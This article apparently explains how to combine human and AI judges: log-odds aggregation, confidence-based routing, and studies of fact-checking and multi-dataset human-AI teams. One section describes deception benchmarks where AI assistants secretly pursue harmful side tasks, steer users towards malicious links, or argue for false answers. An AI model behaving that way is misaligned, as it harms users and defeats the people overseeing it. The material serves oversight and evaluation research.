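The log-odds can't be added here because the umpires are not conditionally independent given the answer "over" or "behind". Both readings also depend on how far the foot was from the line. The precise umpire's reading shows that the foot landed close to the line, so the other umpire's 6 cm must be mostly error, and the 93% no longer makes sense. This problem does not arise in the earlier model, where every yes-case has the same strength and two calibrated probabilities are enough to combine the judges. In practice cases differ in difficulty, so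 adding the log-odds of two calibrated judges can still be misleading.

### Taking the more confident judge's answer

Koriat (2012) found in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that pairs can outscore their better members without talking. He had people do a similar visual task alone and rate their confidence, then paired them on paper and took the more confident member's answer to each question. The 19 pairs scored 69.9%, compared with 67.8% for their better members and 67.0% for their weaker ones. Adding a third person and taking the most confident of the three raised the score to 71.9%.

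Koriat's rule gives the same decisions as adding ratios, because the sum of two ratios has the same sign as the larger one. It should therefore have the same weakness, but Koriat's experiment could not show this because he had matched the members of each pair on accuracy. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) applied the rule to 29 pairs without matching them. The rule beat the stronger member only if the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger member's sensitivity, compared with 41% in theory. One likely reason is that the model assumes people know exactly how reliable they are, whereas these people's confidence was only loosely related to whether they were right.

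The real pairs did better than the rule when their members differed a lot in ability. They tended to side with the member whose confidence better predicted whether they were right. Bang and colleagues also found that standardising the ratings, which Koriat had done to remove differences in how people use the scale, hurt unequal pairs. Standardising gives both members the same average confidence, which removes a real difference between them. A sounder way to put a human's and an AI's confidence on one scale is to look up how often each has been right at each stated level of confidence.

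A more serious problem is that confidence can favor the wrong answer. Koriat included questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. On visual questions that most people got right, his rule scored 85.9%, against 82.5% for the better member. On those that most people got wrong, it scored 19.9%, against 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the weaker one. He suggests that people answer from a common stock of clues and feel sure when the clues that come to mind agree, so confidence follows the popular answer, whether or not it is true. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later studies by Koriat in which people working in pairs kept relying on confidence even when it misled them.

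Koriat still thinks the rule is useful for someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart, as long as most questions are ones that people usually get right. The confidence ratings alone can't show whether this condition holds.

### No rule is safe for every pair of judges

This difficulty is generalised by the No Free Lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues, which states that any fixed rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same judge will do worse than every judge on some set of cases.

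The proof builds such a set of cases. For the rule of adding log-odds, it starts with a pair of reports on which the rule disagrees with the AI. One example is the pair from the beginning of this section, where the AI says 60% yes, the human says 20% yes, and the rule answers no. The proof makes the true answer yes every time that pair occurs, then adds cases where the true answer is no to keep both judges calibrated. In some of these, the AI says 60% yes and the human knows the answer for certain. In others, the human says 20% yes and the AI is certain. On this set, the rule is less accurate than the AI and no more accurate than the human.

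Next, find a pair of reports where the rule goes against the human, such as 90% from the AI and 20% from the human, and repeat the construction with the true answer no. Here the rule loses to the human and does no better than the AI. Mixing the two sets produces one on which it loses to both. With suitable numbers, the mixture looks like this:

| Cases | True answer | AI's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
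|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 60% | 20% | No (wrong) |
| 8 | No | 60% | 0% | No |
| 48 | No | 0% | 20% | No |
| 4 | No | 90% | 20% | Yes (wrong) |
| 36 | Yes | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 20% | Yes |

Both judges are calibrated. For example, the human says 20% in 65 cases, of which 13 are yeses. The AI is right in 97 of the 109 cases and the human in 96. The rule is right in 93. (Yes is the true answer in 49 cases, slightly under half, but correcting the rule for this would not change any of its answers.)

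The construction works against any rule that sometimes overrules the AI and sometimes overrules the human, not just adding log-odds, because every such rule provides the two pairs of reports it needs. A rule that always follows the AI doesn't provide them, so the construction doesn't work against it. It also doesn't work against letting a completely certain judge overrule the AI, since no further evidence can make a calibrated certainty wrong. This exception doesn't cover a judge who is only 95% sure.

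The gains earlier in this section are still real, because each relied on some knowledge of how the two judges' reports are related. The 73% for the opening example and the 96.8% for the normal model both assumed conditional independence, which the 109 cases violate badly. Among the 49 yes-cases, the AI's 60% and the human's 20% coincide 12 times, while we would expect about three under independence. The 96.2% did not assume independence, but it required measuring how often the human is right when the AI is unsure. Peng and colleagues consider rules chosen without either kind of knowledge and ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible dependence between the judges. Their theorem doesn't show how often the bad cases occur in practice.

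The theorem also applies only to the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues point out that if the task is to state a probability and the penalty is the squared error, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worst judge.

In the table above, each row has a different pair of reports, so someone with a record of how such pairs turned out would answer yes to the first row and no to the fourth, and would be right in all 109 cases. In real records, many pairs of reports will have occurred only a few times. Assuming conditional independence reduces the data needed, because an organisation can then measure each judge separately. This is why Kerrigan and colleagues could fit their combination method with as few as ten labelled examples, but their estimates depend on the independence assumption, and ten examples are far too few to check it.

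## What experiments with confidence have found

In the invented example, giving the human the cases the AI was unsure about raised accuracy from 95% to 96.2%. Researchers have tested whether this also helps on real cases, using several kinds of question, and the results are mixed.

### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

The clearest success is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and its reference answers were the majority verdicts of three specially trained raters.

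The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, that the researchers had trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. With two possible verdicts, this share lies between 0.5 and 1, and the AI's accuracy rose fairly closely with it.

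The human raters were 475 people recruited online. They worked without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, the raters' majority vote 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the rest, which came to 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.012).

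The rule changes nothing outside those 280 sentences, so the gain is their share of the total multiplied by the difference in accuracy on them. The humans were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The increase from 87.7% to 89.3% amounts to about 30 fewer errors than the roughly 236 the AI made alone.

The same figures give the accuracies on the 1,638 sentences that the AI kept, about 92% for the AI and 82% for the human majority. Between the confident sentences and the unsure ones, the AI's accuracy therefore fell by 32 points and the humans' by 11. (An appendix to the paper puts the human majority at 84.7% overall instead of 80.6%, which would make the human drop about 16 points.)

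The human judgments in this result came from a small committee. In a later round, single raters working unassisted were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. By the same arithmetic, relying on one such rater per sentence would have gained about 1.0 point instead of 1.6.

Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because combined accuracy was highest around there on the same 1,918 sentences. A threshold picked this way partly fits chance features of one dataset, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact value. A later round with fresh human ratings reached 90.3% at the same threshold, but it reused the sentences and the AI's verdicts, so it tested only whether the result holds with new human ratings.

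### Evidence, practice and pay

An AI that is less accurate than people on a set of sentences might still help them, because it has already done the searching. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten groups of raters, one unassisted and nine that each saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 sentences, single unassisted raters scored 67.3%, and raters who saw only the search results and the quoted evidence scored 73.3%. None of the other eight forms of help improved accuracy significantly, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict tended to accept the verdict when it was wrong.

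The researchers then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing to them brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, two points above routing to unassisted raters. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round and the researchers opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before.

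The results of the next round suggest that practice explains a large part of this. Raters had more experience by then, and single unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing to their majority gave 90.3%, and routing to a majority that had seen the evidence gave 90.5%. On the unsure sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

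After this improvement the human majority scored 85.8%, still below the AI. But the pair scored a point higher than in the first round, even though the AI had not changed. Offering raters money helped less than practice. When they were promised a bonus worth an extra hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, unassisted scores on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

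### Eight datasets and four more right answers

Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers on the fact-checking study, also directed a test of the same idea on much more varied questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used questions from nine datasets covering graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, factual look-ups and conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 400 people recruited online answered the same questions, with three to five answers per question.

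The researchers left one dataset out of the routing experiments because the AI already scored 98.3% on it, so even perfect routing could have added at most 1.7 points. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and kept the other 952 for testing. This avoids the weakness in how the fact-checking study chose its threshold.

On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or 660 right answers instead of the AI's 656. The researchers estimated that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size (the experiment's statistical power). The usual test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the experiment could hardly distinguish this gain from chance. The researchers had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the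 larger gain in fact-checking, but the test portion had fewer.

The following breakdown, from the same study, goes a long way towards explaining the small gain:

| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only the human majority | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

A handover can correct a mistake only on the 85 questions in the third row, so even a perfect rule for when to hand over would score only 77.8%. In the data from Shi and colleagues, where the judges were more evenly matched, such questions made up 12.7% of the total.

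The routing rules sent only 9 of the 85 questions to the humans. The AI's confidence drops when it is wrong, but it drops most on questions the humans also get wrong, and handing those over doesn't help. A higher threshold would send the humans more of the 85, but also more of the 266 questions that only the AI got right. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%, and taking the humans' confidence into account did not raise that limit.

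Routing showed a clear gain on one dataset, FACTS Search, a set of questions people can answer by searching the web. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, or from 156 to 159 right answers out of 180. On the 20 questions where the AI was least confident, the human majority got nine right and the AI six, which matches the gain of three. The questions only humans got right typically needed a single search, while those only the AI got right required chaining several facts.

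The researchers also tried routing parts of questions. GPT-5-mini split each of its least confident questions into an average of about nine smaller ones, answered those on which it was at least 80% confident, passed the rest to a person, and then assembled the final answer. On the 20 FACTS Search questions, this method scored 55%, compared with 45% for unassisted people answering whole questions. But across all 122 of the least confident test questions, it scored 29.5%, compared with 35.2% for unassisted people.

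It also got all 17 of the deception questions in that group wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to make a user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When the AI decides which parts of a case are uncertain, it can leave out the part a human reviewer most needs to see.

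### Confidence on deception tasks

In three of the eight datasets, the judge reads a transcript and has to say whether an AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, the assistant poses as a tutor while steering the user towards something unsafe. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary office task and sometimes secretly carries out a harmful one too. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for a false answer to a factual question.

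The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the confidence gives no information about errors. The researchers compared 19 ways of computing GPT-5-mini's confidence and 20 recalibrated versions. On 191 questions selected from all eight datasets because the AI was unsure of them, the best method scored 0.809, though some of that may reflect differences between easy and hard datasets. On the 306 deception transcripts, the best method scored 0.523.

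If a judge states the same confidence for its right and wrong answers, recalibration can't separate them, because it changes only the number attached to each level of confidence.

People had the most to add on deception. The three deception datasets make up 19% of the test questions but contain 28 of the 85 that only humans got right. On SHADE-Arena, only the humans were right on 14 of the 64 test transcripts, and only the AI was right on 24. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, but the routing rules gained nothing. Without a signal to tell the 14 from the 24, it is still better to side with the AI, as it is when the judges give only their votes.

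Other signals, such as a case's content, might work where confidence did not. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A router could send each case to one judge or the other according to its content, and Shi and colleagues have worked on using a language model for this. But the pattern in Hidden Agenda came from reading cases after the fact, and the test portion contains only seven cases that humans alone got right, so the pattern needs testing on new cases.

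### Weighting both judges instead of choosing one

Routing discards one judge's verdict on every case. A weighted combination keeps both, and the theory of adding log-odds says how to weight them when the judges are calibrated and independent. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, let the data set the weights instead. For a choice between two options, they fitted

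log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

where x_H is the human's confidence, with a plus sign if the human chose the first option and a minus sign otherwise, and x_M is the same for the machine. The fitted weights β reflect how accurate each judge is and how well that judge's confidence tracks accuracy. If a judge habitually claims too much confidence, the fit can reduce that judge's weight, so nobody needs to calibrate the confidence beforehand.

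The method was tested on predicting the results of neuroscience studies. Each of 100 test cases paired the abstract of a published paper with a version in which the language model GPT-4 had altered the results, and the judge had to pick the original. After exclusions, 171 neuroscientists supplied 503 judgments. They were right about 70% of the time overall, with 63.2% of their low-confidence answers and 81.9% of their high-confidence answers correct. The machine judges were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Each model chose the version whose wording it could predict better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

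All three models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. The researchers predicted each case with weights fitted on the other 99, so the gain doesn't come from tuning the method on the test cases. Their statistical comparison is less solid than its p-value below 0.0001 suggests, because the seven teams with a human and the seven without share the same models, people and cases.

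When Yáñez and colleagues used only the judges' choices, without their confidence scores, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams without one. This fits the theory, in which the weaker of two votes without confidence scores is never decisive. On a second task, naming the object in a noisy image, people helped even without confidence scores. One possible reason is that the task had 16 possible answers, so the fitted weights could favour different judges for different objects. Another is that some teams had three members, so two could outvote the third.

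The researchers deliberately chose favourable conditions. They avoided stronger language models and used the test cases with the smallest gap between people and machines, reasoning that a far superior machine might leave nothing for a human to add. Their result is good evidence that a somewhat weaker human can help, but it doesn't show how large a gap a human can overcome.

### Equal accuracy, better confidence

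In most comparisons between AI systems, accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores change together. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) separated them by simulating the AI. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots drift across a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four groups had AIs that were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent confidence.

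| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people ended up about as accurate as the AI alone. When it was most informative, they beat the AI by 12 points, although the AI itself was no more accurate than before. The AI in the last row was about as accurate as the people it advised and 11 points less accurate than the other AIs, which were all 66% accurate. It still helped people more than any of the others except the one with equally informative confidence.

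The last column is calculated from Li and Steyvers' model for someone who is right on 55% of trials, whatever the AI's confidence. The model treats the AI's confidence, on the log-odds scale, as two bell curves of equal width, one for its right answers and one for its wrong ones. Their centres are d standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). The ideal user keeps the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than the user's own accuracy. If the AI's accuracy is p, the user's is q, and w_p and w_q are their log-odds, the pair's accuracy is

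p[1 − Φ(r)] + q[pΦ(r) + (1 − p)Φ(r + d)], where r = (w_q − w_p)/d − d/2

The user sets aside a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers. The first term counts the right answers that the user keeps. The second counts the cases that the user decides alone, multiplied by the user's accuracy.

For the running example, with an AI at 95% and a human at 80%, the formula gives 95.2% when the AUROC is 0.76, 96.2% when it is 0.89 and 98.2% when it is 0.99. Perfect separation could not raise accuracy above the oracle's 99%. These figures assume that the human is just as accurate when the AI is unsure as when it is confident, which was roughly true by design in the dot experiment but not true in the two studies of routing.

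### How far each judge falls on the hard cases

Routing worked for fact-checking but barely worked across the eight datasets, even though the AI's confidence fell on difficult questions in both studies. Comparing each study's overall results with its results on the questions where the AI was least confident shows why. Those questions were 280 of the 1,918 sentences in the fact-checking study and 122 of the 952 test questions in the eight-dataset study.

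| | Fact-checking | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all questions | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all questions | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, its least confident questions | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, the same questions | 71.3% | 35.2% |

In both studies the AI lost far more accuracy on these questions than the humans did. In fact-checking, the AI lost 27 points and the humans lost 9. The humans had started 7 points behind, so the 18-point difference put them ahead. Across the eight datasets, the AI lost 31 points and the humans lost 15. The humans had started 19 points behind, so the difference of 16 or 17 points still left them slightly behind.

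So handing over the cases the AI marks as unsure helps only if its accuracy falls so much more than the human's on those cases that the human becomes the more accurate of the two. In the running example the original gap is 15 points, so the AI's accuracy has to fall by more than 15 points beyond any fall in the human's. This may not happen if the AI's confidence doesn't track its errors, because its accuracy then hardly falls on the unsure cases, as on the deception transcripts. It also may not happen if the unsure cases are hard for people too, as many were across the eight datasets.

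More accurate AI systems make it harder for a weaker judge to have influence, because the gap between the two widens and the AI is unsure in fewer cases. The language models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones would be further ahead on many of the same questions. But more accurate models often have more informative confidence. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC across 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension benchmark, though some fairly inaccurate models had very informative confidence.

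Once an organisation has fixed a threshold, it can check whether routing would help by getting correct answers for only a sample of the cases below it, because the AI decides the rest either way. In the fact-checking study, 280 such sentences were enough to show that the human majority did better than the AI on them (p = 0.006). The sample has to be new, because testing a threshold on the data that suggested it makes routing look better than it is. The organisation needs another sample when the reviewers gain practice or the AI changes.

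## Adding more judges

Adding a third judge can give the weaker human's vote influence. The human's weight stays the same, but the other two votes may now split closely enough for it to tip the result. A judge's vote can be decisive if the others can split so that the difference in weight between the two sides is less than the judge's own weight. With only one AI at 95%, that difference is 2.944, so an 80% human's weight of 1.386 is too small to change the result.

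The strongest judge no longer decides every case alone once the weights of all the others add up to more than its own. Equivalently, the product of the weaker judges' odds must exceed the strongest judge's odds. This assumes, as before, conditional independence, a base rate of one half and equally bad errors.

### Weak judges as tie-breakers

Shapley and Grofman's three judges at 55%, 60% and 70% fail this test because the weaker two have joint odds of 1.83, below the strongest judge's 2.33. If the 55% judge improves to 65%, the joint odds rise to 2.79 and the group passes. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan state the general rule for groups of three, which is that a simple majority beats following the expert if each pair of weights adds up to more than the third.

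Another example from Shapley and Grofman has two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Following one of the strong judges is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. The best weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The three weak judges have a combined weight of 1.216, less than the 2.197 of a single strong judge, so they can never outvote the two strong judges when those two agree. But the strong judges disagree in 18% of cases, and their votes then cancel. The majority of the weak judges decides these cases and is right in 64.8% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

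(Shapley and Grofman print the weights as .9542 and .1761 and label them natural logarithms, but they are base-10 logarithms. The slip changes no decision, because switching the base multiplies every weight by the same number.)

A human could have the same role beside two AI systems. Suppose both AIs are right 95% of the time, the human is right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. The AIs disagree in 9.5 cases out of 100, and if the human decides those, the group is right about 97.9% of the time. The human can still decide the disagreements if one AI is less accurate than the other. If the better AI is right 95% of the time, the other has to be right more than 82.6% of the time, because the gap between the two AIs' weights is then smaller than the human's weight.

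The benefit of adding judges depends heavily on the AIs making different mistakes, which is doubtful for systems that learned from much the same text. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a paper on panels of language models titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

### How many humans it takes

With only one AI, which is 95% accurate, the extra judges have to be human. When two humans who are each 80% accurate agree, their odds of being right are 4 × 4 = 16:1, just short of the AI's 19:1. When both disagree with the AI, the AI is right 54% of the time, so giving all three an equal vote is worse than using the AI alone. The humans would overrule the AI in 7 cases out of 100, correcting 3.2 mistakes and introducing 3.8, and accuracy would fall to 94.4%.

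Three humans who agree have 64:1 odds of being right. When all three oppose the AI, they are right 77% of the time, and following them in those cases raises overall accuracy to 96.8%. Each human's vote can now change the outcome, but only when the other two already oppose the AI, which happens in 7% of cases.

The table shows the best rule for different numbers of humans, calculated for the running example. (With an even number of humans, a coin settles ties in the last column.)

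| Humans | Overrule the AI when | Accuracy with the AI | Human majority alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | Never | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | All 3 oppose it | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| 4 | All 4 oppose it | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| 5 | At least 4 oppose it | 98.0% | 94.2% |
| 7 | At least 5 oppose it | 98.8% | 96.7% |

The fourth human adds almost nothing because an AI vote has 2.944/1.386 = 2.12 times the weight of a human vote. To overrule the AI, the humans who oppose it must outnumber those who support it by at least three, so a three-to-one split against it is not enough.

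When judges are equally accurate, the probability that their majority is right depends on their accuracy and the margin of the vote, not on the size of the group. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each judge's accuracy and q = 1 − p. For 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

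So a panel should report its count as well as its verdict. The majority of five humans is right 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. Someone who hears only the verdict has just two judges to weigh, the panel and the AI, and does best to follow the AI, which is right 95% of the time. Someone who also hears the count can be right 98.0% of the time by following the panel when it votes unanimously or four to one, and the AI otherwise.

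The number of humans needed grows slowly with the AI's accuracy. An AI at 99% has odds of 99:1, so four unanimous humans, with odds of 256:1, can outvote it. At 99.9% the AI's odds are 999:1, and five humans just exceed them at 1,024:1. The benefit of adding humans shrinks much faster. Adding four to the 99% AI raises accuracy to about 99.25%, but adding five to the 99.9% AI prevents fewer than one mistake per 100,000 cases. The number needed also depends on the humans' accuracy. Against an AI at 95%, it takes eight unanimous humans if each is right 60% of the time, and two if each is right 82%.

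Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove a more general result for groups that give everyone an equal vote. Adding two judges to an odd-numbered group makes its majority more accurate if the newcomers' combined weight is greater than that of the strongest existing member. For example, a group of 70% judges becomes more accurate when a 60% judge and a 65% judge join, however large the group is and even though its average accuracy falls. The newcomers change the result only when the existing members split by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Two humans at 82% meet the condition beside the AI, but two at 80% don't. With the two at 82%, a simple majority of the three is right 95.3% of the time.

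### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on the humans making different mistakes. Suppose that in a fraction r of cases the three humans all give the same verdict, perhaps because they consult the same misleading source, and otherwise judge independently. Each is still right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8r + 0.512(1 − r) and all three are wrong with probability 0.2r + 0.008(1 − r). The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are the first probability divided by the second. Once r exceeds about 10.7%, these odds fall below the AI's 19:1, and the three humans have no more influence than one.

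A small amount of copying lowers the odds quickly because independent humans are hardly ever wrong together. All three err together in 0.8% of cases at r = 0 and in 2.7% at r = 10%, and the pair's accuracy falls from 96.8% to 95.1%.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If r is 20%, five humans who all oppose the AI have odds of only about 10:1, because they may all have copied the same mistake. Four out of five have odds of 64:1, because the dissent shows that they judged independently. In this model it is best to overrule the AI on a vote of four to one and to follow it on a vote of five to none. Real reviewers don't switch so cleanly between copying and independence, so nobody should adopt this rule, but a unanimous panel can be weaker evidence than its size suggests.

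The fact-checking raters in Jain and colleagues' study give an idea of how much real reviewers' errors overlap. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time. If five such raters erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, but the measured majority was right 80.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, since sentences received 5.5 ratings on average and ties counted as "inaccurate". Differences in ability between raters can't explain the shortfall, because *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reports that when independent judges differ in accuracy, their majority does at least as well as that of equal judges with the same average.

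In the model where the raters move as one, a majority accuracy of 80.6% implies that r is about 62%. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority, which implies about 34%. The more practised raters of the later round were right 82.7% of the time individually and 85.8% by majority, with 3.6 ratings per sentence. A majority of three independent raters with that individual accuracy would be right 92% of the time, so r is about two thirds. All three estimates are far above 11%.

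Shared difficulty can produce the same pattern without any copying. Suppose each human is right on 90% of the easy cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 40% of the hard ones, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three humans is right 84.8% of the time and a vote of five 85.7%, but a very large panel falls back to 80%, because it gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong. When three humans all agree, the odds that they are right are 13.5:1, which is still too low to outweigh the AI.

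Humans may also share mistakes with the AI. Suppose each human is right on only half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and on about 82% of the others, which keeps their overall accuracy at 80%. Letting three humans overrule the AI when they all disagree with it then raises accuracy from 95% to only 95.03%, even though the humans don't influence one another. In this example, the correlation between a human's errors and the AI's is 0.17. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41.

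### What theorems say about correlated votes

Several theorists have tried to work out how much correlation a group can tolerate. Arrhenius and Markström set out a theorem that Ladha proved in 1992. Let d be n(p̄ − ½), where n is the number of judges and p̄ their average accuracy, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows when the judges' errors are positively correlated. A majority is then right with probability at least

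d²/(σ² + d²)

This guarantee needs only the judges' accuracies and the correlation between each pair. Positive correlation lowers it, and negative correlation, where one judge tends to be right when another is wrong, raises it. The guarantee is conservative. For five independent humans who are each right 80% of the time, the guaranteed accuracy is 73.8%, while their majority is right 94.2% of the time. The guarantee could reassure someone worried about a large group, but it is too weak to show whether a small panel should overrule an AI that is right 95% of the time.

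Pairwise correlations can't settle whether three unanimous reviewers should prevail over the AI. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes to Kaniovski the point that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations don't fix the joint pattern of votes. Suppose three humans are each right 80% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. They may still all err together in anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases. At 0%, they are all right in 52% of cases and their unanimous verdict is always correct. At 4%, they are all right in 48% of cases, so the odds that their unanimous verdict is correct are 12:1 and the AI still wins. An organisation therefore has to count how often all three are wrong together.

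Correlation also limits how much can be gained by adding people. Suppose each judge has a noisy numerical reading, as in the earlier model of two people judging the same fact, and the noise in any two readings has correlation ρ. Averaging k readings reduces the noise as much as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent readings would. Clemen and Winkler studied this limit on dependent sources in 1985. With a correlation of 0.25, five reviewers are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than four. Even a huge panel of 80% humans who share their full readings would then reach only about 95.4%, barely above the AI.

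In the extreme case, everyone in the group has the same information. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example where the better candidate wins with probability p, each voter's own accuracy, however many people vote. Large groups can be reliable despite some correlation, but the average covariance between voters has to become small as the group grows, a condition that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* credits to Pivato. Adding reviewers with the same training and search engine doesn't meet this condition.

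Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people who share errors as a bloc. An organisation would find the best rule within each bloc, measure the bloc's accuracy, and give it a single vote weighted by its log-odds of being right. In one of their examples, nine voters who are each right 60% of the time form three districts, and errors within a district are related. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time, while letting each district vote and then taking the majority of districts is right 90.5% of the time. If three reviewers always agree, their bloc is right 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer, so it has no influence beside the AI.

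### Asking a second human only after a disagreement

Panels are expensive, and the extra opinions usually change nothing. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a cheaper arrangement. A human and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second human, also judging independently, decides. The outcome is always the same as a majority vote of the AI and the two humans, because the second human's vote can't change the result when the first two votes agree.

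If each human is right with probability h, the AI with probability m, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

h² + 2hm(1 − h)

The average number of human judgments per case is one plus the chance that the first human and the AI disagree. In the running example, the tree is right 94.4% of the time and uses 1.23 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three humans, with the third asked only when the first two disagree, is right 89.6% of the time and uses 2.32. The tree is better on both counts, but it is still less accurate than the AI alone.

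Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer diagnosis (two datasets), deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts (two datasets) and predictions of whether a defendant would be arrested again. In one dataset, 157 dermatologists and an image classifier had judged the same 100 photographs of skin lesions. The tree beat the three-human majority on all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 humans.

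It was also less accurate than the machine alone on all six, including the rearrest predictions. The machine there was a simple model with two inputs, age and number of prior crimes, and was only slightly better than the people. The researchers had set the machine's cut-off for predicting yes to suit the tree, but the ranking was the same when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

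### When the tree beats the AI alone

The tree gives a different answer from the AI only when both humans oppose it. So the tree is more accurate than the AI exactly when two humans who agree against the AI are right more than half the time. This holds whatever the correlations are. With independent errors, it means that the square of a human's odds has to exceed the AI's odds, which sets a ceiling on how good the AI can be:

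| Each human's accuracy | The tree beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

The AI also has to be more accurate than a single human, or else three humans would do better than the tree. Between those limits, the tree beats both the AI and the human majority. If each human is right 80% of the time, the AI's accuracy has to be between 80% and 94.1%, and the AI in the running example is just outside that range.

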